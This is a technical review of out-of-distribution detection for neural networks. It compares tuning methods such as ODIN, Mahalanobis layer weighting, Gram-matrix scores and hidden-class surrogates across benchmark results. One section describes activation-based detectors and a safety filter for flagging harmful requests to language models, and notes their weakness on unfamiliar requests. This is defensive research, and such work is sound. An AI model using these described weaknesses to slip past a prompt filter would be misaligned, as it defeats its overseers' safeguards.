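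| Dataset | With class labels, adjacent outliers | Without class labels, adjacent outliers | Without class labels, far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 70.8% | 52.0% | 99.7% |
| Cars | 69.2% | 52.5% | 98.1% |
| Food | 78.8% | 61.1% | 99.8% |

Two of the three results without labels are indistinguishable from guessing, even though the same detector is nearly perfect on the far outliers that papers usually use to test such methods. Scoring the same features by Mahalanobis distance changed the figures by about three points, and features from other label-free tasks scored at most a few points above 50% on faces and cars. The failure is milder when the classes look different from one another. With a quarter of the CIFAR-10 classes held out, the label-free detector reached 77.6% and the softmax score 85.3%, with large variation between splits.

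These results support the practical warning more than the word "must". On food, the features evidently kept some information about the classes. The test used networks trained from scratch on each dataset, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, so it doesn't show how features learned from far larger and more varied collections would perform. Ren and colleagues' tests on CLIP and ViT suggest that such features can contain a good deal of information about classes they weren't trained on, though those tests used class labels to fit the score.

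Yang and colleagues included one detector built on large-scale pretraining. CLIPN, which extends CLIP, needs the names of the known classes but no labelled training images from the dataset. Its best version reached 81.1% on cars and 84.9% on food, well ahead of the softmax classifier trained with labels, but its best result on faces was 58.7%. Yang and colleagues found that many captions in its training data named the make and model of a car, whereas pictures captioned "angry" often showed no face, and one showed a fist. The captions could therefore serve as class labels for cars, but less reliably for faces.

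The argument also applies to features trained with class labels, as with the airplane and the cat–dog classifier. Class labels make the features more likely to contain the relevant differences, because new classes often differ from old ones in the same ways that the old ones differ from each other. But labels don't guarantee this, and an AUROC of about 70% on faces and cars is still poor.

Whether the blindness does any harm depends on what counts as an outlier. Yang and colleagues give the example of a system meant to detect any disease, which still does its job if it treats a new disease as a known one. A system that must name the disease would give a wrong answer, and a detector trained without class labels might not flag the new disease as an outlier.

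## Tuning a detector on labelled outliers

Fitting a score usually leaves some settings to choose, such as how much weight to give each layer of the network. In-distribution data alone can't determine them, because a good setting must separate in-distribution inputs from outliers. The most direct solution is to try different settings on validation data labelled as in-distribution or outlier, and keep whichever works best.

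### ODIN's temperature and perturbation

ODIN, Liang, Li and Srikant's refinement of the softmax score, has two settings. The first is a temperature $T$, which divides the logits before the softmax:

$$p_k(x; T) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}.$$

A high temperature makes all the probabilities more alike, but it can also change which of two images gets the more confident prediction. Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and airplanes produces the logits 10, 7 and 0 for a photograph of a slightly dog-like cat, and 5, 0 and 0 for an outlier. At $T = 1$ the top probability is 95.3% for the cat and 98.7% for the outlier, so the outlier looks more normal. At $T = 1000$ the probabilities are 33.48% and 33.44%, so the cat does. The ordinary softmax probability depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the runner-up, which is small for this cat. At a high temperature it depends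 on how far the top logit exceeds the average of all the logits. (With only two classes these amount to the same thing, and the temperature has no effect on the ranking.)

The second setting is the size $\varepsilon$ of a small change that ODIN makes to the image before scoring it. The change moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction makes the predicted class $\hat{y}$ more probable:

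$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat{y}}(x; T)\big), \qquad S(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x'; T).$$

For small $\varepsilon$, this raises $\log p_{\hat{y}}$ by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Images whose predictions are sensitive to small changes therefore gain the most confidence. That improves detection if in-distribution images tend to be more sensitive than outliers.

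Neither formula determines which values to use. To compare ODIN with their own method, Lee and colleagues chose from four temperatures between 1 and 1,000 and eleven perturbation sizes between 0 and 0.2. One of the 44 combinations, $T = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, is the softmax score, so a developer who tunes ODIN on suitable outliers is unlikely to do much worse than with that score.

### Layer weights for the Mahalanobis distance

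Lee and colleagues added two tuned parts to their Mahalanobis distance. One is a perturbation like ODIN's, which moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that brings the features closer to the nearest class mean. The other is a combination of layers. They compute a separate distance $d_\ell$ at the end of each block of the network, using class means and a covariance for that layer, and add them up with weights:

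$$S(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell \, d_\ell(x).$$

The layers need weights because the most useful layer depends on the outliers. In a DenseNet (an image network) trained on CIFAR-10, earlier layers often did better than the last one at detecting two of the outlier datasets, TinyImageNet (reduced-size photographs from 200 ImageNet classes) and LSUN (photographs of scenes).

Lee and colleagues choose the weights by logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum of distances that best predicts whether an image is in-distribution or an outlier. The validation set has 1,000 images of each kind, and its outliers come from the same dataset as the test outliers. This goes further than trying a few values of a setting, because it trains a small classifier on known outliers, with the distances as inputs.

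The following results are for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as outliers both in validation and in the test:

| Score | Perturbation | Layer weights | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | no | no | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | yes | no | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis | no | no | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis | yes | no | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis | no | yes | 91.5% | 98.4% |
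| Mahalanobis | yes | yes | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The two tuned parts together reduce the share of missed outliers from 45.5% to 3.6%, and either of them alone achieves most of this. Without them, the Mahalanobis distance is far behind tuned ODIN. (Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' test of ODIN on the same two datasets gave a detection rate of only 49.1%, so the results depend heavily on the set-up.)

Lee and colleagues tuned the detector separately for each pair of datasets, so the one they tested on house numbers has different settings from the one they tested on scenes, even when both use the same network. A deployed system would need one detector for both.

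### What the outlier labels contribute

The table shows how much the perturbation and the layer weights add when a developer tunes them on the right outliers. To see how much of that gain depends on the in/out labels, Lee and colleagues repeated the tuning with adversarial images in place of real outliers. They made these by shifting every pixel of in-distribution images slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. This requires each image's class label but no in/out labels.

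The next table gives the ResNet's detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate. "Real" means the detector was tuned on outliers from the same dataset as the test outliers, and "adv." means it was tuned on adversarial images.

| Training data | Outliers | Softmax | ODIN, real | ODIN, adv. | Mahalanobis, real | Mahalanobis, adv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.5% | 86.6% | 40.3% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
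| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 44.7% | 72.5% | 69.6% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 45.4% | 73.8% | 70.0% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3% | 62.7% | 12.2% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 20.4% | 49.2% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8% | 45.6% | 31.6% | 90.9% | 56.6% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 98.4% | 94.1% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 79.0% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
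| SVHN | LSUN | 74.3% | 77.3% | 76.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Lee and colleagues claim that their method can be tuned without real outliers "while maintaining its performance". This is wrong for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, whose detection rate falls by 50 points on house numbers, 34 on LSUN and 21 on TinyImageNet. For the CIFAR-10 network, the rate falls by 21 points on house numbers but barely changes on the other two datasets.

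The claim looks better supported for the DenseNet, which Lee and colleagues tested on the same nine pairs. Eight of its detection rates fell by no more than about one point, but the ninth, for CIFAR-100 and house numbers, fell from 82.5% to 62.2%. Across both networks, the Mahalanobis detector lost less than five points in 13 cases and twenty or more in the other five. A developer without real outliers cannot tell whether the loss will be small or large.

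The paper also makes a weaker claim, that the Mahalanobis detector tuned on adversarial images still beats ODIN tuned on real outliers. This is true in 15 of the 18 cases, and the three exceptions all have house numbers as outliers. The Mahalanobis detector also beat the softmax score in every case, but ODIN did not. With the CIFAR-100 ResNet and house numbers as outliers, ODIN tuned on adversarial images had a detection rate of 12.2%, compared with 20.3% for the softmax score, so tuning on the wrong images can be worse than not tuning at all.

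For one pair, CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the ResNet's detection rate was 54.5% without tuning, 75.8% when tuned on adversarial images and 96.4% when tuned on real outliers. About half of the gain from tuning therefore depended on the in/out labels.

### Validation outliers that differ from the real ones

Real outliers from the same source as the test outliers are the best case for tuning, and a developer can rarely count on having them. The two-class example in the plane shows what can go wrong. At 5% false alarms, the plain Mahalanobis distance detects only the outlier off to the side, (0,2), and the relative distance detects only the one between the classes, (2,0). Both are special cases of a score with one setting, $w$:

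$$S_w(x) = d_{\text{class}}(x) - w \, d_{\text{single}}(x).$$

Here $d_{\text{class}}$ is the squared distance to the nearest class mean and $d_{\text{single}}$ is the squared distance to the mean of the single Gaussian. Setting $w = 0$ gives the plain distance and $w = 1$ gives the relative one. A developer who compares these two values of $w$ on validation outliers like (2,0) will choose $w = 1$, and the detector will then miss outliers like (0,2). Validation outliers like (0,2) lead to the opposite mistake.

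With both kinds of outlier available, the developer could find a value of $w$ in between that works for both. At $w = 0.6$ the two outliers score 4 and 5.9, and only about 2% of in-distribution inputs score 4 or more, so a threshold set for 5% false alarms catches both. The validation outliers have to differ from the training data in the same directions as the real ones, but they don't have to match them exactly.

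Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured this kind of loss by using three datasets instead of two. They trained on the first dataset, used outliers from the second to choose a detector's settings and threshold, and tested the detector on outliers from the third. They used seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise, which gave 308 combinations for each method. For comparison, they ran 46 tests in which the validation and test outliers came from the same dataset.

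Accuracy fell most for methods that had more freedom to adapt to the validation outliers. The extreme case was an ordinary network trained to distinguish the first dataset from the second. It was nearly perfect on those two datasets but averaged only 68% accuracy with outliers from the third, where guessing would give 50%. ODIN, which has only two settings and a threshold, was the most accurate method on larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy there was still below 80%.

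These figures don't isolate the effect of tuning, because Shafaei and colleagues also chose the threshold on the validation outliers. If those outliers are easy to detect, the best threshold for them may be too high for harder ones. A threshold set from in-distribution data alone would avoid this part of the loss. The test may also be harsher than necessary, since each run uses only one dataset of validation outliers. Shafaei and colleagues advise developers to collect as wide a variety of outliers as they can.

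Another experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that the loss depends on how closely the outliers used for tuning are related to the ones to be detected. They tuned the Mahalanobis detector on adversarial images from the simplest attack on the classifier, which changes the image in a single step, and tested it on images from other attacks. For a ResNet trained on SVHN, the AUROC on an attack that repeats the same step many times was 95.4%, compared with 97.2% after tuning on that attack. On DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, it was only 72.2%, compared with 95.7% after tuning on DeepFool.

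The OpenOOD benchmark uses a compromise between Lee and colleagues' two datasets and Shafaei and colleagues' three. Zhang and colleagues take validation outliers from 20 TinyImageNet classes for networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and from part of OpenImage-O, a photograph collection, for networks trained on ImageNet. They keep the validation outliers' classes separate from the test outliers' classes so that a detector can't score well just because it was tuned on the same kinds of object.

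However, the test outliers include other images from TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O, so the validation images come from the same collection as one of the five or six test datasets. They may share its image quality and style. A developer who doesn't know where the outliers will come from can't choose validation images this way. The remaining test datasets, such as house numbers and textures, better reflect that developer's situation.

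In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined how much the choice of validation outliers matters for more recent detectors. They tuned several detectors on different outlier datasets from OpenOOD, using a DenseNet and a ResNet, and compared the error rates on each test dataset. Some detectors' error rates varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of the detectors changed.

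They conclude, much as Shafaei and colleagues had eight years earlier, that the problem is worst for detectors with many settings. With more settings, a detector can adapt more closely to whatever distinguishes one particular set of outliers. The detectors they work with vary widely in how many settings they have. ReAct limits unusually large feature values and has one setting, the limit. PLF passes every feature through a function made of three straight segments, which takes seven numbers to specify.

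A benchmark that tunes every detector on the same outliers is fair in that no method gets better information than another, but a different set might suit a different method. Mondal and colleagues also say that OpenOOD's creators chose its tuning sets for their favourable properties, which would make the published results somewhat optimistic for a developer who has to find outliers without such guidance. Mondal and colleagues have an interest in this conclusion because they propose a way of tuning without outliers, but the observation that existing detectors depend on the tuning set doesn't rely on their proposal.

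### How few outliers are enough

Lee and colleagues tuned on 1,000 outliers, which may be more than a developer can find. Soenen, Van Wolputte and colleagues (2021) tested much smaller validation sets in *The Effect of Hyperparameter Tuning on the Comparative Evaluation*. They ran six classical anomaly detectors that work directly on tables of numbers, without a neural network, on 16 datasets about subjects such as spam and heart arrhythmia. Outliers made up 0.4% to 18.7% of the examples, depending on the dataset, so a validation set of 100 examples often contained only a few outliers.

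On average, 100 labelled examples were enough to improve on the default settings. For four of the six detectors, tuning gave roughly half the improvement that the best possible settings would have given. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, gained the most: its AUROC rose by 6.4%. The other two detectors got worse, and needed about 250 examples to match the best single default. One of them, the one-class support vector machine, had an average AUROC of 77% with default settings and 75% after tuning, although the best settings would have given 88%.

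Good results on the validation set didn't carry over to the test set. For the one-class support vector machine, the AUROC on the two sets differed by an average of 16 points, compared with 3 points for the most stable detector. The number of settings tried doesn't fully explain this. The isolation forest, which isolates unusual points by splitting the data at random, improved with tuning even though Soenen and colleagues tried 1,200 combinations of its settings.

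They also give a formula that shows why very small validation sets are unreliable. If a detector assigns scores at random, its AUROC on $m_0$ in-distribution examples and $m_1$ outliers approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance

$$\frac{m_0 + m_1 + 1}{12\, m_0\, m_1}.$$

With 95 in-distribution examples and 5 outliers, a useless detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the detector has a 5% chance of scoring 72% or more. With 1,000 of each, as in Lee and colleagues' tuning, it has a 5% chance of scoring 52% or more. The number of outliers, $m_1$, matters most here, because adding in-distribution examples can't reduce the variance below $1/(12\,m_1)$. A developer who tries hundreds of settings on five outliers and keeps the best is likely to pick one that did well partly by luck.

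In these experiments, the validation and test outliers came from the same dataset. The results therefore show how many validation outliers a developer needs when the source matches, but not how well a few outliers from another source would work.

### Ten harmful requests

If the features are good, a developer can use a few labelled outliers to train the detector as well as to choose its settings. Training a detector on known outliers is called *outlier exposure*, and the few-shot version uses a handful of them. Fort and colleagues found in 2021 that few-shot outlier exposure improved even detectors that were already good at detecting near outliers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues applied the method to a language model, with ordinary requests for help as the in-distribution data and harmful requests as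 the outliers.

They first built a detector that used no harmful requests. They took the activations of one layer of the model as features and fitted a single mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the ordinary requests. There are no natural classes of request, so they couldn't use the relative Mahalanobis distance. They instead subtracted a distance that ignores the correlations between features:

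$$S(x) = (f(x) - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu) - (f(x) - \mu)^\top \Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1} (f(x) - \mu),$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ keeps only the variances of the individual features. The result is high for combinations of features that are unusual even though each feature is normal by itself.

Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The point (1,−1) breaks the correlation and scores 20 − 2 = 18, while (1,1) follows it and scores about −1. The point (3,3) scores about −8.5, even though both its features are three standard deviations from the mean. Like the relative distance, this score can miss inputs that are extreme in an ordinary direction. It still had a higher AUROC than the plain distance at every layer and model size that Bai and colleagues tested.

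The highest AUROC across all layers and models was about 85%, from a middle layer of a model with 52 billion parameters. The detection score uses no in/out labels, but finding the best layer requires harmful requests, so a developer without any would have to guess which layer to use.

Bai and colleagues then added ten harmful requests. They left the language model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its activations to separate these ten from all the ordinary requests in the training set. They copied each harmful request many times to give both groups equal weight. They then used the classifier's output as the score instead of the distance. The AUROC was 94% for the largest model, with a standard deviation of 2 points over different random choices of the ten requests. For a model with only 13 million parameters it was 86%, slightly higher than the best result that a model 4,000 times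 as large achieved without harmful examples.

This is a large gain for ten labels, but the harmful requests in the test came from the same dataset as the ten examples. The detector is also a classifier trained on known outliers, like the network whose accuracy fell to 68% in Shafaei and colleagues' test. A linear classifier on fixed features is much less flexible than a whole network, so its accuracy may fall less on new kinds of outlier, but this experiment doesn't test that. Bai and colleagues point out that the distance score measures how far a request is from the ordinary ones and doesn't depend on which harmful requests are available, so it could filter out other unwanted requests too. For instance, a coding assistant could use it to reject questions that aren't about coding.

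A developer who has examples of harmful requests can also treat them as part of the in-distribution data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a safety filter built this way for software based on language models. The training prompts are labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and the filter fits a mean for each label and a shared covariance, as Lee and colleagues do with classes of images. It flags any prompt far from both means as an outlier.

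In this design, "unsafe" is one of the classes the filter predicts, whereas Bai and colleagues' detector uses "harmful" to mark outliers. Their harmful examples show the detector what outliers look like, which works best if future outliers resemble them. The safety filter uses the same examples to learn the unsafe class. Its outlier score is for prompts that resemble neither the safe nor the unsafe examples, and the developer still has no examples of such prompts.

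## Tuning a detector without labelled outliers

A developer who has no known outliers can choose a detector with few settings, or can tune one on substitutes for the missing outliers. The least demanding options need only a formula and some in-distribution images, while others need dozens of extra networks or a supply of inputs from a system already in use.

### ODIN without outliers

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) set both of ODIN's parameters without using outliers. They fixed the temperature at 1,000 because earlier experiments had suggested that raising it further brings no gain.

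For the perturbation size $\varepsilon$, they take a set $V$ of in-distribution images that the network hasn't trained on. They perturb these images by each of six sizes between 0.0025 and 0.08 and keep the size that makes them look most normal:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\min_\varepsilon \sum_{x \in V} S(x'_\varepsilon),$$

where $x'_\varepsilon$ is the perturbed image. This step uses neither in/out labels nor class labels. However, the formula measures only how much confidence in-distribution images gain. Hsu and colleagues assume that outliers gain less, which a developer without outliers can't check.

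Their other change is to the classifier itself. A softmax classifier takes for granted that its input is in-distribution, so it estimates

$$p(\text{class} \mid \text{in}, x) = \frac{p(\text{class and in} \mid x)}{p(\text{in} \mid x)}.$$

Suppose an airplane photograph has a 10% probability of being in-distribution and a 9% probability of being an in-distribution cat. Both probabilities are suitably low, but their quotient, the probability that the photograph shows a cat given that it is in-distribution, is 90%. Hsu and colleagues therefore build each logit as a quotient, $z_k = h_k(x)/g(x)$, and measure normality by the largest $h_k$ instead of the softmax probability. In their most robust version, $h_k$ is the cosine of the angle between the features and a weight vector for class $k$, and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network also computes from the features.

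Training uses only class labels, so nothing forces $h_k$ and $g$ to behave like the two probabilities. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments. The next table gives detection rates for a DenseNet at a 5% false-alarm rate. "Tuned" means tuned on outliers from the test dataset. The untuned Mahalanobis distance gives every layer the same weight, and both untuned methods choose $\varepsilon$ with the formula above.

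| Training data | Outliers | ODIN, tuned | ODIN, untuned | Mahalanobis, tuned | Mahalanobis, untuned | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.2% | 48.7% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 92.4% | 51.9% | 95.0% | 90.9% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 96.2% | 59.2% | 97.2% | 91.7% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 70.6% | 35.3% | 82.5% | 43.3% | 77.0% |
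| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 42.6% | 59.4% | 86.6% | 82.0% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 41.2% | 64.0% | 91.4% | 82.6% | 93.8% |

Generalized ODIN beats the tuned Mahalanobis distance in five of the six rows. The comparison is imperfect because Hsu and colleagues copied the tuned figures from Lee and colleagues' paper and computed the others on their own networks. In the last two rows, ODIN does much better untuned than tuned, which suggests that the networks differ in some way that affects the results.

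The developer has to retrain the network with class labels, so can't add the method to a finished classifier. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a ResNet fell from 78.5% to 75.8%.

Generalized ODIN also has trouble with near outliers. Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs from half the classes of DomainNet, a collection that shows the same kinds of object in photographs, sketches and other styles. On photographs of the remaining classes, Generalized ODIN had an AUROC of 69.8%, compared with 75.1% for the softmax score. On sketches of the known classes, it had an AUROC of 84.5%, compared with 75.5%. A developer who treats sketches of known objects as in-distribution would count many of those detections as false alarms.

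### Gram matrices

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) presents a score that needs no outliers and works with an already trained classifier. The score checks whether the features at every layer are consistent with the class the network predicts.

Each layer of an image network has a number of channels, and each channel has a value at every position in the image. Arrange these values in a matrix $F$ with one row per channel. The Gram matrix $FF^\top$ then has an entry for every pair of channels, which is large when both are strongly active in the same places. Sastry and Oore also compute higher-order versions,

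$$G^{(p)} = \left(F^{p}\,(F^{p})^\top\right)^{1/p},$$

where the powers apply to each entry separately and $p$ runs from 1 to 10. Higher orders give more weight to the strongest activations.

For each class, the detector records the smallest and largest value of every entry over all the training images that the network assigns to that class. When a new image is tested, an entry has zero deviation if its value is within the range for the image's predicted class. Otherwise, the deviation is the distance to the nearest limit as a fraction of that limit. For example, if an entry ranged from 2 to 4 for training images classified as dogs, a value of 5 in a new image classified as a dog gives a deviation of 0.25, and a value of 1 gives a deviation of 0.5.

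The score adds up the deviations in each layer, $\delta_\ell(x)$, and then combines the layers:

$$S(x) = \sum_\ell \frac{\delta_\ell(x)}{\text{mean of } \delta_\ell \text{ on in-distribution validation images}}.$$

The denominators replace the layer weights that Lee and colleagues fitted on known outliers. They put the layers on a common scale but don't show which layers separate outliers best. The method uses class labels only to train the network, because the ranges depend on predicted classes.

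For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, whose Mahalanobis detector suffered so badly when Lee and colleagues tuned it on adversarial images, the results are impressive:

| Outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned on real outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images | Gram matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% | 80.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% | 94.8% |
| LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% | 96.6% |

Sastry and Oore report results for 24 combinations of network, training data and outliers. Their score has the best detection rate in 15, ties for the best in six, and comes second to the tuned Mahalanobis distance in three, where it is 11 to 16 points behind. They also say that the score does poorly on near outliers, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 network.

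The user doesn't need to tune anything on outliers, but the design of the method still depended partly on in/out labels. Sastry and Oore compared twelve variants, for example using deviations from the mean instead of from the range. They recommend the one that was generally most robust at detecting known outliers, though no variant was best in every case.

### A network without any data

Sometimes a developer has a trained network but not even in-distribution images, perhaps because the training data are private medical records. Begon and Geurts (2021), in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, collect scores that use only the network and the new input, such as the softmax score. Another is the angle between the input's features and the weight vector of the predicted class, which should be small if the network has learned that class well.

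Another group of scores uses batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each channel by its mean and standard deviation in the training data. The network stores these means and standard deviations, so it contains a rough summary of the training data after the data are gone. If the rescaled channels of a new image have means far from 0 or standard deviations far from 1, the image is unusual.

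These scores work well on some outliers and badly on others. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a score based on the channel means had an AUROC of 100% on random noise and 22.7% on LSUN scenes. Begon and Geurts therefore add most of the scores together. To put them on similar scales, they first subtract each score's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both measured on images of uniform random noise. They use the noise only for scaling, not as example outliers, but it still affects the result because a score that varies a lot on noise gets less weight in the sum.

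| Outliers | Softmax score | Sum of scores | Linear classifier trained on known outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.9% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 87.1% | 88.9% | 90.8% |
| LSUN | 90.1% | 91.6% | 96.1% |

The last column shows the AUROC when Begon and Geurts train a classifier on the same scores, using half of each outlier dataset. In/out labels therefore add two to five points, even though the training and test outliers come from the same source. The sum ranked second to this classifier in most of their tests. However, it improves on the softmax score by less than two points on the two harder datasets, and they found that new classes closely resembling the training data were difficult to detect with any of these methods.

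### Artificial outliers

The detectors above have almost no settings. A developer who wants a more adjustable detector can tune it on surrogate outliers. Images of random noise are the easiest surrogates to make. Adversarial images take slightly more work, since each one requires a gradient computation and a class label.

Each surrogate has its own setting. Mondal and colleagues drew every pixel of a noise image from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 32, 64 or 128, and made adversarial images with three perturbation sizes. They found that results vary significantly with the noise level, which earlier papers seem to have picked by hand. The developer therefore has to choose a noise level without knowing which one produces images most like the real outliers.

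Surrogates can also combine real images. In *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions*, Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues (2022) replace a rectangle in an image of one class with part of an image of another, such as part of a dog in a picture of a cat. They then corrupt the result with noise, fog, blur or similar effects. They use these images to train a classifier with an extra "reject" class, so they have no separate score to tune.

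They explain the two steps with a picture much like the earlier example of two classes in the plane. Mixing images from two classes produces points between the classes, like (2,0), but none far off to the side, like (0,2). Corruption also produces points around the edges. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the method detected 98.7% of house-number images at a 5% false alarm rate, 18.4 percentage points more than Generalized ODIN in the same comparison.

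The developer needs class labels to pick images from different classes, and must train the classifier with the extra class. This training may also conflict with the developer's definition of an outlier. If the rectangle is tiny, the result is essentially a blurred or noisy image of a cat, which the classifier learns to label "reject". This suits a developer who wants to reject blurred images, but not one who wants the classifier to handle them.

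### Hiding some of the classes

Mondal and colleagues' own method hides some of the training classes from the network and uses real images from those classes as surrogate outliers. For CIFAR-10, the developer might hide the cats and trucks, train a new network on the other eight classes, and tune a detector to separate those eight from the cats and trucks.

1. Choose a number $M$ of classes to hide, and pick that many at random.
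2. Train a new network on the remaining classes, with the same architecture as the original.
3. Draw several validation sets, each with images of the remaining classes as in-distribution examples and images of the hidden classes as outliers.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with other random choices of $M$ classes.
5. Search for the detector settings $\phi$ that give the lowest average loss over all the networks and validation sets.
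6. Do all of this for several values of $M$. For each, draw fresh validation sets, recompute the loss at the best settings, and keep the $M$ that does best.
7. Use the resulting settings with the original network, which has seen every class.

With $N$ networks and $R$ validation sets for each, the average in step 5 is

$$\ell(\phi \mid M) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{R} \sum_{j=1}^{R} L(\phi;\, f_i, V_{ij}),$$

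where $f_i$ is the $i$-th network, $V_{ij}$ is its $j$-th validation set and $L$ is the negative of the AUROC. Averaging keeps the settings from depending too much on one choice of hidden classes. If the developer hid only trucks, for example, the detector might adapt to whatever is peculiar about trucks.

Hiding too few classes produces surrogate outliers that lack variety, but hiding too many makes the new networks too different from the original for their settings to carry over. Mondal and colleagues make this transfer easier by defining several settings relative to the features of the in-distribution data. For example, a limit on large feature values can be the 90th percentile of those features instead of a fixed number.

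Step 6 is a weak point. The fresh validation sets come from the same hidden classes and the same networks, so they only guard against settings that happen to suit particular images. Changing $M$ also changes how hard the hidden classes are to detect, so the $M$ with the best AUROC may simply be the one with the easiest task. The results on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, support this concern. For three of the five detectors, the procedure selected the $M$ with the lowest or joint lowest average AUROC of the four values tried, though in each case it was only about 0.9 points below the best.

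Step 2 takes the most computation. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues tried five values of $M$ with ten random choices each, which required 50 extra networks. They needed 80 for CIFAR-100, 12 for ImageNet-200 and 30 for ImageNet-1K. A developer can reuse the networks to tune several detectors. Mondal and colleagues consider the amount of computation manageable for image classifiers but warn that it could be prohibitive for large language models.

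#### Results compared with noise and adversarial images

They tuned five detectors on all three surrogates. ReAct and PLF appeared earlier in this report. ASH sets most features to zero, keeping only the largest, and VRA is a simpler relative of PLF. The table shows how often each surrogate led to the highest AUROC over 27 combinations of network and outlier dataset. The counts come from the paper's AUROC figures because its own tallies contain some errors.

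| Detector | Number of settings | Noise best | Adversarial images best | Hidden classes best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLF | 7 | 3 | 2 | 22 |
| VRA | 3 | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| Nearest neighbour (three ties) | 1 | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| ReAct | 1 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| ASH | 1 | 7 | 16 | 4 |

Hidden classes have the clearest advantage for the two detectors with several settings. For PLF on ImageNet-200, tuning on them gave an average AUROC of 87.1%, compared with 81.5% for noise and 80.3% for adversarial images. On CIFAR-100, hidden classes gave 80.9%, adversarial images 80.1% and noise only 67.6%. A developer who can't train 80 extra networks would lose very little there by using adversarial images.

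Mondal and colleagues overstate their result for PLF on ImageNet-1K. They write that their method had the highest AUROC on all five outlier datasets with a ResNet-50, but in their table it leads on only three. Noise was better on the other two, by 5.1 points on textures and by 0.1 on OpenImage-O.

The counts for the nearest-neighbour score are less informative than they seem, because all six of its wins on CIFAR-10 are by less than 0.1 points. Its only setting is the number of neighbours, $k$, but tuning it on the wrong surrogate can greatly reduce performance. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, and iNaturalist photographs of plants as outliers, the AUROC was 63.8% after tuning on noise, 86.0% after tuning on hidden classes and 86.4% after tuning on adversarial images. This is probably because noise is so unlike any photograph that many values of $k$ detect it equally well, so the developer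 doesn't learn which of them will work for plants. A surrogate that works well with one network may also work poorly with another. With MobileNet-V2, all three surrogates led to an AUROC of 62% to 63% on the same outliers.

#### Results compared with real outliers

Mondal and colleagues also compared their method with tuning on the validation outliers that OpenOOD provides. This comparison is demanding because those outliers come from the same collections as some of the test images. The table lists the AUROC after tuning on real outliers, then after tuning on hidden classes.

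| Training data | PLF, near outliers | PLF, far outliers | ASH, near outliers | ASH, far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.7% → 86.8% | 92.7% → 90.6% | 75.3% → 78.0% | 78.5% → 80.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.8% → 80.9% | 80.7% → 80.4% | 78.2% → 78.4% | 80.6% → 79.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.2% → 82.7% | 93.2% → 90.0% | 82.4% → 82.0% | 93.9% → 92.7% |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.8% → 78.1% | 95.3% → 91.9% | 78.2% → 78.2% | 95.7% → 95.3% |

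The two often perform about equally well, as Mondal and colleagues say, but PLF loses about three points in three of its eight comparisons. Across all five detectors, hidden classes did better than real outliers in 12 of 20 comparisons on near outliers but in only 4 of 20 on far ones, a pattern they don't discuss. They had hoped that a detector tuned on hard cases would handle easy ones too. Hidden classes are themselves near outliers, since they come from the same collection as the training data, and settings that suit them don't seem to be quite the best for inputs that look completely different.

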